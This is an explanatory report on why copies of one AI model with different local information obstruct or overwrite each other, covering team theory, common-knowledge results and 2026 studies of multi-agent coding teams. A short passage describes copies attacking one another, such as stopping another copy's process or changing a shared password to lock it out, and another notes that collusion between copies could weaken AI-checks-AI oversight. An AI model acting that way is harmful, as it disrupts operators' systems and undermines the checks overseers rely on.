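# Conflict Among Copies of One AI Model Acting on Different Local Information

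## What counts as a copy, and what counts as conflict

Copies of one AI model are separate running sessions of the same model. They conflict when they serve the same goal but undo or work against one another's actions because each sees only part of the situation. Suppose two copies look after an online shop. One monitors the web servers, sees customers' requests queuing for the database, and raises the limit on database connections. The other monitors the database, sees that its memory is almost full, and lowers the limit. The queue then returns, and the first copy raises the limit again. The shop keeps breaking as they reverse each other's changes, even though each change is a sensible response to what that copy sees.

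Running many agents at once has become ordinary, and one person can now do it. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents running at once. The group proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents on that problem sent 2.7 million messages.

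Part of the reason is that training a leading model is very expensive and duplicating it is easy, so developers can spread the expense over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). The paper also lists reasons a single owner might put several agents on one job: the parts may need doing at the same time in different places, the whole may be too complex for one agent, or the owner may want a spare in case one fails.

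### One set of weights, many sessions

Training a language model sets its weights, a very long list of numbers. To run the model, a server uses the weights *w* and a stretch of text, the context *c*, to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, p(next | *w*, *c*). The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model's tools have returned. A second session applies the same *w* to a different *c*. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during a session, so whatever the model learns in that session exists only in its context or in notes the model saves elsewhere.

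A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. It has the same weights as the other copies but its own context, tools and history. Local information is anything one copy can see or remember that the others may not.

Commercial products build in this separation. Claude Code, the programming tool of the AI company Anthropic, can start helpers called subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any task), tools and permissions. It returns only a summary, so the session that started it receives its conclusions but not the files and logs they are based on.

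Claude Code also offers agent teams. Anthropic describes each teammate as a separate Claude instance with a fully independent context. Teammates write to each other directly and can share a task list. They don't each get a separate working copy of the project's files, so Anthropic advises users to assign each teammate different files. Without that division, a team is set up like the shop, with several private views and one common object that anyone can change.

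Copies with identical weights start with the same assumptions, but their later beliefs depend on what they see. To use invented figures for the shop, suppose the model initially considers "the limit is too low" and "the limit is too high" equally likely. A long queue is four times as likely if the limit is too low, so the copy at the web servers moves to 80 per cent for "too low". Full memory is four times as likely if the limit is too high, so the copy at the database moves to 20 per cent for "too low". Neither copy has reasoned badly, but if one copy had seen both readings, and they were independent evidence, the two factors of four would have cancelled and left it at 50 per cent. It would then have had good reason to leave the limit alone and look for a third explanation, such as one slow query that holds connections open.

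Real models don't reason exactly by the rules of probability, and they choose their words partly at random, so even two copies with the same context can act differently, though they seem to do so less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes a set of experiments on groups of Claude models, notes that agents differ only in their context, their underlying model, and their scaffolding, the software that feeds the model text and carries out its commands. Where all three match or nearly match, the agents act very much alike, even with a wide range of actions open to them. So when two copies with the same scaffolding act in sharply opposed ways, the first thing to compare is their contexts.

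### Senses in which two AIs are the same

People call two AIs "the same" on several grounds, and the grounds come apart.

Two models are copies in the strict sense if all their weights are identical, and in a looser sense if developers made both by further training (fine-tuning) of one original. Copies in the looser sense can behave in conflicting ways, as an experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The two fine-tuned versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this fine-tuning. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the result doesn't indicate how often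 models fine-tuned from one original diverge by accident. It does show why a study of conflict between copies should use models with identical weights. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of different training for the effects of different information.

Copies can also differ in context. If a model writes a program and then reviews it in the same session, the reviewer has all the information the writer had. If the review takes place in a new session, the weights are the same, but the reviewer has only the information someone pastes in. Shared memory is an intermediate case. Two sessions with separate contexts may read and write the same notes, but they share information only to the extent that each writes it down and the other looks it up in time.

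A model that plays both sides of a chess game has one set of weights but two opposed goals, while models from rival companies can work toward the same result. A shared goal here means an outcome that the people in charge want all the copies to bring about, so that one copy's loss is no gain to another. Giving copies identically worded goals is not enough. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences, whereas two members of a team that wins or loses together have identical ones. Two copies with the same prompt, "get your job finished first", have symmetric preferences, because "your" refers to a different job in each session.

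The conflicts considered here are between copies with the same weights and the same goal but different contexts. Whether the copies also share a memory varies from case to case, and an operator can change it. Having the same weights rules out many ordinary explanations of conflict, such as a difference in ability or in the developers' values. Hammond and colleagues suggest that models derived from a common base may find it easier to reason about one another. This is plausible, because a copy can work out what it would do in the other's place. But the answer helps only if the copy knows the other's context, which is the local information it lacks.

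### Obstruction and attack

Interference between copies varies widely in seriousness. Obstruction means undoing, blocking or duplicating another copy's work without targeting that copy. An attack targets the other copy itself, for example by stopping its process or removing its access.

In the shop, resetting the connection limit is obstruction. Running a script that resets it every minute is also obstruction, because the script acts on the setting and leaves the other copy free to work. Deleting the other copy's account is an attack. Logs record commands, so they usually show which kind of conflict occurred by showing what the command acted on. The distinction is less clear when a copy changes a shared password to protect its setting, because this also locks the other copy out. The only evidence of whether it intended that may be the reasoning it wrote down beforehand, if that was saved.

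A copy can attack another copy, in this sense, without being hostile or knowing what it is attacking. For example, it might shut down what looks like a runaway program but is actually another copy doing its work.

### Four causes

Conflicts that look the same can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another. A useful way to identify the cause is to ask what change would have ended the conflict.

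In the shop as described, the copies conflict because they have different information. If each copy had both dashboards, they would have no reason to fight over the limit. In general, different information is the cause of a conflict if pooling everything the copies know would end it.

In another version of the story, the owner has told one copy to cut the hosting bill by a third and the other to keep every page loading in under a second. Both orders serve the shared goal of making the shop profitable, but the copies can see each other's dashboards and still disagree about how many servers to rent. The cause is their assignments, meaning the instructions each received, and someone with authority has to say which comes first. Experiments often mix this cause with the previous one. When Anthropic set three copies to rewrite one program in three different languages, the instructions were incompatible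 from the start, and the copies also did not know about each other at first.

Copies with different assignments do not have to conflict. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and other groups to prove that it can break down. At most one side could be right, but attempting a proof did not interfere with attempting a disproof. Each group talked among its own members, and trying both was a good way to get the answer. Conflict arises when incompatible orders apply to the same object, such as a program that can run in production in only one language.

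Scarce shared resources are another cause of conflict. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Better information alone would not have created more bandwidth, but scarcity rarely causes conflict by itself. Copies that shared one goal and knew the value of every waiting job could let the most valuable one go first. Scarcity leads to conflict when each copy cares only about its own job, or when none of them can tell whose job is more urgent.

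The last cause is mistaken identity, in which one copy takes another for an intruder, a fault or an enemy. The database copy in the shop might see the limit go back up for the fifth time, under an account name it does not recognise, and conclude that somebody has broken in. This is also a lack of information, since the copy does not know who is acting, but it needs separate treatment because the remedy is different. Sending the web servers' figures will not persuade a copy that thinks they come from an intruder. Proof that the sender is a friend would address that mistake, but it would not settle what the limit should be.

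One incident can have several causes, and one cause can lead to another. For example, copies that see different dashboards may keep reversing each other's changes to a database. If the reversals then look like sabotage to them, they start responding to a supposed enemy as well as managing the database.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective, meaning they rank the possible outcomes alike, but fall short of the best outcome they could reach together. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives partly differ reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as rival pricing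 programs keeping prices high.

Under this scheme, the quarrel in the shop is miscoordination, even though it looks like a fight. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use "conflict" more narrowly than they do. This report uses the word in its everyday sense, for any case of parties obstructing or attacking each other, so copies that share a goal can still be in conflict.

The four causes do not each fit neatly into one category. Different information leads to miscoordination when the copies share a goal, although Hammond and colleagues also treat unequal information as a risk factor for conflict. Clashing assignments cause miscoordination as long as each copy treats its instructions as a means to the common goal. Once a copy pursues its instructions for their own sake, the copies have different objectives in practice, whatever their owner intended, and the failure becomes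 conflict. Scarcity can turn miscoordination into conflict in the same way. Mistaken identity is harder to classify, because the copies share a goal but at least one of them acts as if it faced an opponent. The risk of collusion, where copies cooperate when they should not, limits the remedies for all of these failures. Some safety methods have one AI check another and depend on the two not cooperating, so a channel that helps copies recognise and trust each other could also weaken those checks.

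It is debatable how long miscoordination will remain a problem. Hammond and colleagues expect it to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas conflict between agents with different aims could get worse as models become more capable. They argue that if agents have the same preferences and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt, since the leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. This argument looks sound for copies that know they are working together, but it is weaker where time is short or messages take a lot of resources to send. Hammond and colleagues add that agents must first know when they need to coordinate, and on what, whereas in the shop the only sign either copy had of the other was a number that kept changing back.

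## How a shared goal leads to incompatible actions

Economists have a theory for groups whose members want the same result but know different things. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, offered it as a first step in the scientific study of organisations, and called the simple kind of organisation it covers a "team". Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Because this definition excludes rivalry and private ambition, which cause much of the trouble in real organisations, any failure in a team must come from how information is divided among its members or from the rules they follow.

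### One payoff and several deciders

In a team of two, chance picks a state of the world, *s*. Member 1 sees only *y*₁, some part or trace of *s*, and member 2 sees only *y*₂. Each then acts, and the team receives a single payoff *u*, which depends on the state and on both actions. The team's problem, as Arrow (1982) explains in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, is to choose the members' rules jointly and in advance. Rule *d*₁ turns whatever member 1 sees into an action, and *d*₂ does the same for member 2. The best pair of rules maximises the expected payoff,

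E[*u*(*s*, *d*₁(*y*₁), *d*₂(*y*₂))].

Rule *d*₁ cannot use *y*₂. Arrow calls this restriction informational feasibility: a decision cannot depend on more than the decider knows.

In Arrow's example, several managers each hold a stock of a different resource, and each knows only the size of their own. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so the smallest contribution determines the output, and any excess is wasted when it could have earned something elsewhere. If the managers knew all the stocks, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest one. Without that knowledge, the best rule is for each manager to contribute their stock up to a fixed ceiling, the same for everyone, and put the rest to its other use. The ceiling depends on how large the stocks are likely to be, not on their actual sizes. So a good team member follows a rule that allows for what the others might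 be seeing, rather than doing what would be best if its own information were complete.

### Two copies and two repairs

A hypothetical example shows the harm in ignoring this. Two copies maintain one service. On any occasion, each copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that only it can see. One repair gains 10, but two simultaneous repairs interfere with each other and bring the service down, which loses 100. Doing nothing gains 0.

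Suppose each copy repairs any fault it finds. Exactly one copy finds a fault with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and both do with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected value is 0.32 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = −0.8, so the owner would do better to switch both copies off. Each repair still looks right given what its copy has observed, because the fault is real and fixing it is worth 10. Testing could easily miss the problem. A collision happens on one occasion in 25, so ten trial runs have about a two-thirds chance of producing none.

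If only one copy makes repairs, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. This is still better by 2.8, even though the faults the other copy finds go unrepaired. The copies need to know only which of them makes repairs, and they don't have to exchange any messages.

Identical copies with identical instructions may lack even that. If nothing distinguishes their roles, any rule for one is a rule for both, and the only freedom left is to act at random. Let each copy repair a fault it finds with probability *p*, so that it makes a repair on a fraction 0.2*p* of occasions. The expected value is

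10 × 2(0.2*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*) − 100(0.2*p*)² = 4*p* − 4.8*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 5/12, where the slope, 4 − 9.6*p*, is zero and the value is 5/6, about 0.83. By leaving most of the faults they find unrepaired, the copies gain something, but less than half of what a simple division of roles would bring. They still collide on one occasion in 144. With these payoffs, a rule that prevented all collisions would have to forbid repairs altogether.

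If each copy sees everything the other sees, and they repair exactly one fault whenever any exists, the value is 3.6, because at least one fault exists with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This requires a rule for when both have found a fault, such as "the lower-numbered copy goes first". Without such a rule, the copies would still get 3.2 from the occasions with a single fault, but acting at random when there were two would add at most 0.03. The total would be 3.23, so information helps more than roles here. If faults were certain, the order would reverse: a fixed repairer would get 10, and fully informed copies with no way to tell themselves apart would get 0.83. How much sharing helps depends on how often the copies have something to do at the same time.

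### One rule for every copy

Copies run on the same weights, so the random rule with *p* = 5/12 is closer to practice than it may look. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied such shared rules in games where the members have a common payoff and swapping their places changes nothing. They proved that every locally optimal shared rule is a Nash equilibrium. A shared rule is locally optimal if no small change to it, made by all the members together, raises the expected payoff. It is a Nash equilibrium if no single member can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own behaviour, however large the change.

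The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the rule is locally optimal, but one member could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Now suppose every member shifts a tiny probability, ε, to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to ε², which is far smaller. A single switch raises the payoff by assumption, and multiple switches are too rare to cancel the gain. The small joint change therefore raises the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is locally optimal.

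In the repair example, a copy that has found a fault knows that the other makes a repair with probability 1/12. Repairing is worth (11/12) × 10 − (1/12) × 100 = 5/6, and holding back is worth (1/12) × 10 = 5/6. Neither choice is better, so the copy has no reason to depart from the rule. When training has brought a shared rule to a local optimum, no copy has a reason to depart from it, but developers must retrain at least two copies to improve the result.

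The theorem also covers copies assigned to posts with different locations and tools, provided each copy was equally likely to get any post when the developer fixed the rule. The rule can then specify an action for each post, so the copies act differently while following the same rule.

Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside certain degenerate games (roughly, those where members are indifferent by coincidence), a locally optimal shared rule is stable under small, unequal changes by several members if and only if it is deterministic. The 5/12 rule is random, so it is unstable, and a slight difference in one copy, from a changed prompt for example, can change the other's best choice. If one copy repairs the faults it finds with probability *q*, the other gains 10 − 24*q* by repairing a fault it has found instead of holding back. At *q* = 5/12 the gain is zero, so both choices are equally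 good. If *q* rises to 0.5, repairing loses 2 and the second copy should never do it. If *q* falls to 0.4, repairing gains 0.4 and the second copy should always do it.

This can still end well if one copy drifts towards always repairing and the other towards never repairing, since that division of roles is worth 2.0. But if each copy decides that the other has become more hesitant, both will repair everything, and they will be back at −0.8.

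Emmons and colleagues tested how common such fragile rules are by generating random games with two to five players and two to five actions. In 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on their size, the best shared rule they found chose actions at random and was therefore unstable. None of the best rules had this problem in games where the highest payoffs came from everyone choosing the same action. This contrast matters more than the percentages, because randomly drawn payoffs are a poor guide to real jobs. A uniform rule is fragile when the copies should do different things, but not when they should all do the same thing. Experimenters have measured how often identical agents collide when they should act differently.

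Sometimes a designer can avoid the fragile case with little loss of reward. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* while the other nine choose *c*. Ten identical robots do best to choose *a* every time, giving up the small extra reward for a stable rule.

### Longer jobs

So far each copy has made one decision. Real jobs run for many steps, and each action changes what the copies see next. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it with a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. At every step all the agents act. The current state and their joint action determine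 the probabilities of the next state and the size of one common reward. Each agent then receives its own observation. A plan gives each agent a local policy, which maps that agent's own history of observations to its next action. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The number of possible histories makes the problem hard. With two possible observations per step, one agent could have about a million histories after 20 steps. A policy must specify an action for each, so even with only two actions there are 2 to the power of a million ways to choose the actions for that last step alone. Whether a choice is good for one agent also depends on what the other agent does after each of its own million histories.

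Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents, with fewer steps than states, the problem is complete for a class called NEXP, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in exponential time. No method can find the best plan in every case within a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this limit follows from a proved theorem about computing time and doesn't depend on an open question such as P versus NP. The worst cases most likely take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. Fast methods exist for one agent that sees everything. Planning is harder for one agent with a partial view, where known methods take exponential time at worst, and harder still when the view is split between agents who must act separately.

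In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues imagine an enormous grid to be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each of two agents learns the position of one square, but not the other agent's square, and names a tile for it. The agents avoid a penalty only if their tiles could both belong to the same correct tiling. Since any pair of squares may come up, they are sure to succeed only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid.

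Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that some decentralized control problems can be solved exactly in polynomial time when the agents' actions don't affect each other's surroundings or observations and the task has a suitable goal. They also found that allowing communication can improve the agents' performance but did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied. Tsitsiklis and Athans, cited in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, proved that even the one-shot team problem is NP-hard in general.

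These results, which concern worst cases and perfect plans, rule out a general planner that could take any job, with any division of information, and quickly return the best possible instructions for every copy. Operators will therefore have to settle for workable rules that leave some cases uncovered. The results don't show that ordinary teams of copies must fail, and some problems are easy to solve. The repair problem, for example, took one line of calculus.

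### Talking until they agree

Copies with different information might resolve their conflict by comparing opinions, and a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) makes this look promising. The theorem applies to two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence is quite different. Common knowledge is a strong condition because both must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

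To prove this, let *P* be the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between the two. *P* covers a range of situations, in each of which person 1 has some private evidence. Person 1's probability for the event is *q*₁ in all of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given *P* is the average of person 1's probabilities across these situations, so it is also *q*₁. The same reasoning for person 2 shows that it equals *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

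Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen it land heads once and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other has seen it land tails once and puts the chance at 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen one toss, they can swap estimates, work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but repeated exchanges make their estimates equal.

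Copies of one model come about as close to a common prior as two agents can, since they have the same weights. But the copies in the shop didn't meet the theorem's other condition, because neither knew that the other existed, let alone what it believed. Posting each copy's opinion on a shared page would help, but the theorem requires more than each knowing the other's opinion. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states in which two people know each other's probabilities, 1/2 for the first and 1/3 for the second, and still differ because the second can't be sure that the first knows the figure of 1/3.

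Agents that share a prior and know each other's probabilities can still disagree. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. Among them, it must be common knowledge which prior the two agents share, that both update it by the rules of probability, and that both update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which the agents share a prior, update correctly, and know each other's probabilities, but disagree because one of these facts is not common knowledge. Running agents fall short on all three. A copy may not know that the other account belongs to the same model. Language models follow the rules of probability only loosely. And a copy may have taken a broken sensor's reading for the truth, which gives its partner good reason to discount its reports.

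A more basic limit is that Aumann's theorem is about beliefs, and agreeing on beliefs doesn't guarantee compatible actions. In the repair example, the copies can agree on every probability and payoff and still both start a repair.

### Messages that may not arrive

To act together, copies need to know that they have agreed. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. General A sends word to attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that the message arrived. General B receives it and sends a confirmation, but doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A can acknowledge the confirmation,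 but then A doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

No number of messages is enough to secure agreement when any of them might be lost. To show this, *Converging on common knowledge* (2019) supposes that *n* is the smallest number that suffices. If losing the last message would spoil the agreement, its sender needs confirmation that it arrived. That confirmation would be message *n* + 1, so *n* was not enough. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

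Halpern and Moses (1990) explained why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also proved that common knowledge cannot be attained where communication is not guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited*, by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, states more exactly that nothing can become common knowledge in such a system unless it would have become so without any messages. The only procedure that never lets one general attack alone is therefore one under which neither ever attacks.

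*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a long chain of confirmations may not come close to common knowledge. In the paper, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. Even when many statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" are true, the players' situation is very different from one in which the game is common knowledge.

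How much this matters for copies of a model depends on the task. The generals must act together or not at all, and they demand certainty. The two repairers only need to avoid acting at the same time, and for that a sensible default is mostly enough. Waiting when no message arrives is much safer here than going ahead. Suppose copy A repairs any fault it finds, and copy B makes a repair only after a message from A reporting that A has found nothing. If a fraction *ℓ* of messages is lost, the expected value is 3.6 − 1.6*ℓ*. A lost message can leave a fault unrepaired but can never cause a collision. Suppose instead that B goes ahead unless it receives a warning that A is making a repair. The expected value is then 3.6 − 4.4*ℓ*, because a lost warning may bring the service down. The two arrangements are equally good if no messages are lost. If every message is lost, the first earns 2.0, which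 is what the copies got without messages when only one made repairs, and the second earns −0.8, which is what they got when both did.

The copies must have the default before messages start to fail. The operator can easily arrange this by putting the same rule in every copy's instructions and stating there that every copy has it.

### Whether identical agents with one goal can conflict

People sometimes argue that such agents cannot conflict at all. The reasoning has three premises:

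1. The copies rank all outcomes alike, so a plan that is best for one is best for all.
2. They have the same weights, so each can work out that plan.
3. Each then carries out its own part, and the parts of a good plan do not clash.

The first premise is true by assumption, and it is useful because once the best joint plan is in force, no copy can improve on it by departing from it. The second is doubtful because the best plan can be hard to compute. The third fails even when the plan is trivial. In the repair example without messages, the best plan is for one copy to repair and the other not to. Both copies can work this out, but the plan doesn't tell either copy which role to take.

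Thinking alike helps identical agents only with tasks where all of them should do the same thing. If their contexts match, they will choose alike, so both will repair or both will hold back. If their contexts differ, they may choose differently, but each choice will reflect what that agent happens to have seen rather than what the other needs.

Game theorists call this difficulty equilibrium selection. "A repairs" and "B repairs" are both equilibria, and each is worth 2.0. If each copy assumes that it is the repairer, they collide and the value is −0.8. If each assumes that the other is, neither makes the repair. In both cases, each copy follows its part of an equilibrium, but the two copies follow different ones. When the copies share a goal, a single announcement, a name, or a rule based on position, like the right-of-way rules for aircraft, is enough to solve the problem. The Center on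 Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which deals mainly with systems built separately by different developers, explains that communication alone solves such pure coordination problems fairly easily, but may not when each side prefers a different agreement.

The article also describes a prior selection problem. Agents can start from different but equally reasonable assumptions about one another, and rationality alone doesn't determine which are right. One side may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and the conflict escalates. The article suggests that such differences could come from the random starting values of a network's weights or from accidents of training. Copies with identical weights don't differ in either of these ways, but they can still acquire different assumptions from their contexts. Suppose the two repairers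 have agreed that whoever has the more serious fault goes first. One copy has spent the day dealing with outages and sees any warning as the start of another. The other has just read a report on data loss and fears for the disks. Each reports that its own fault is the more serious one, and both begin repairs. If they had agreed to compare something both would count in the same way, such as the number of customers affected, only one of them would have started.

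## Stale views and overwritten work

Copies can destroy each other's work without disagreeing about anything. All it takes is for a file to change between the moment one copy reads it and the moment that copy writes to it. Suppose two copies look after the shop's delivery charges, which are all in one file:

1. Copy A opens the file to add a charge for Norway, so the file's text is now in A's context.
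2. Copy B opens the same file, corrects the charge for France and saves it.
3. A adds Norway to the text in its context, which still has the wrong French charge, and saves the whole file.

A has overwritten B's correction, which database engineers call a lost update. No error message appeared, and A has no reason to think it removed anything. If B looks again, it will find that someone has put the mistake back.

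Copies of a language model are prone to overwriting each other's work because text in a copy's context stays as it was when the copy read it, and a copy may work for a long time before it saves. The risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose copy A takes six minutes between reading a file and saving it, and each of the other copies saves the same file about once an hour, at random moments. With one other copy, the chance that A's view is out of date when it saves is about 10 per cent (1 − e^−0.1). With ten others, it is 63 per cent (1 − e^−1).

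Software can prevent a lost update by refusing to save a file that has changed since the agent last read it. This check doesn't catch changes to other files the agent relied on, a problem that *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) calls a stale dependency. Giving each agent its own files makes such clashes rarer but doesn't end them, because agents still read shared files and sometimes edit them.

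Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that would suit the shop. One programmer adds a cache, a store of recently used prices, and modifies the existing update function to clear a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Another, unaware of this, writes a new function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works by itself, but the new function doesn't clear the cache. The shop can therefore go on quoting 100 for an item that now costs 80, even though neither programmer edited the other's code.

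### Testing a stale view by itself

To measure this effect, Xia and colleagues counted a test only if it passed with each of two changes alone and failed with both together. In one experiment, a script altered functions in the web framework Django, for instance by renaming them or adding a required argument. GPT-5.5, which had not seen the alterations, wrote code that used those functions. The two sets of edits merged without overlap, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the model received a short message describing the finished alteration, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

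If the cause of a conflict is whatever would have ended it when changed, then different information was the cause in most of these runs. But the researchers chose alterations that would break things, and the message was complete and accurate, which a message from a copy in the middle of a job could rarely be.

The same researchers also looked for clashes in real work, using 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted. A model redid both changes in each pair separately, and one of the 834 runs showed interference. The rate for unfinished work could be higher, because review had probably already made the original changes compatible and the researchers had excluded pairs whose edits overlapped in the text.

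Their first attempt at grading had found far more interference, most of it false. They had tested each change alone against only its own task's tests, but tested the combination against both sets. If one change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure showed up only in the combined run and looked like a conflict between the two changes.

### Teams that choose their own tasks

In those experiments the other party was a script or a finished change. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, studied copies working side by side. Each team had one to five copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The team had to write twenty small functions, each in its own file, for one of three projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics.

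The researchers varied how much the tasks depended on each other. In the highly parallel version, eighteen tasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten tasks formed a chain, each depending on the one before, and the other ten were independent. In the highly serial version, the chain had sixteen tasks. In one experiment, software divided the tasks among the agents beforehand and gave each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose tasks as they worked.

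Since every task had its own file, two agents never needed to write in the same place. Teams that chose their own tasks still got in each other's way, and the researchers recorded three kinds of violation:

- Agents edited the same file simultaneously and silently overwrote each other's work.
- An agent completely rewrote a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent started on a function before the function it depended on existed.

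In one run, the agents' view of the task list went stale within a single round. Every agent received a list of the tasks and their owners at the start of each round, and all the agents replied at once. Three Gemini agents saw that the first task was free, and all three claimed it. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. The system had a lock that refused edits to a file while another agent held it, but such a lock doesn't check whether the agent making the edit has seen the latest version.

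| Median result | Tasks assigned beforehand | Tasks chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Gap between slowest agent and average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Speed-up is the time one agent takes divided by the time the team takes, so a speed-up of 0.88 means the team takes about 14 per cent longer than a single agent. The tasks partly explain the low speed-ups. If a fraction *p* of the work can be spread over *s* agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For five agents, the limit is 3.6 in the highly parallel version, where *p* is 0.9, and only 1.2 in the highly serial one, where *p* is 0.2. But the same limits applied to both kinds of team, so they can't explain the difference between the teams.

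Teams that chose their own tasks also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed no task. In one Gemini run, 45 per cent of the replies achieved nothing, and an agent with no work left offered to "stand by and cheer them on". The one advantage of letting teams choose their own tasks was that they waited less for slow members, because an agent that finished early could start another task.

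The medians probably make these teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated any run that hit the time limit, up to twice, and excluded it if it still didn't finish. Only the teams that chose their own tasks needed repeats, 91 in all. The study also provides little evidence about the quality of the finished code, because the agents themselves decided when a task was complete.

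It also does not isolate information as the cause, because agents in both experiments saw the same list of tasks and owners. The pre-assigned agents also had a fixed role, the same advantage that helped the two repairers.

### Compatible features, divided knowledge

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, come closer to separating the effects of different information from those of different instructions. They gave two agents, usually copies of one model, a feature each to add to the same program. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in an isolated environment, but could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. They had already written a joint solution for every set of features to make sure the features were compatible, so the agents' assignments differed but did not conflict.

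For comparison, one agent built both features. GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks alone and 183 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Success should fall somewhat if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But the drop was steeper than it would be if the features succeeded or failed independently, in which case 68.6 per cent for two would imply about 57 for three and 47 for four.

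Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not help them complete more tasks. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9 per cent of tasks whether or not they could talk. One pair had to add two options to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in total, and carefully agreed who would edit which lines, but never settled whether one of the options should be on or off by default. One agent correctly had it off, and the other reported it as on.

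In another case, one agent rewrote the part of the file where its partner had added two functions. The merge went through with no conflicts, but both functions were missing from the result. The system was designed to prevent lost updates like this one, but merging software compares lines of text, and it can combine two edits without a conflict into a program that neither agent intended.

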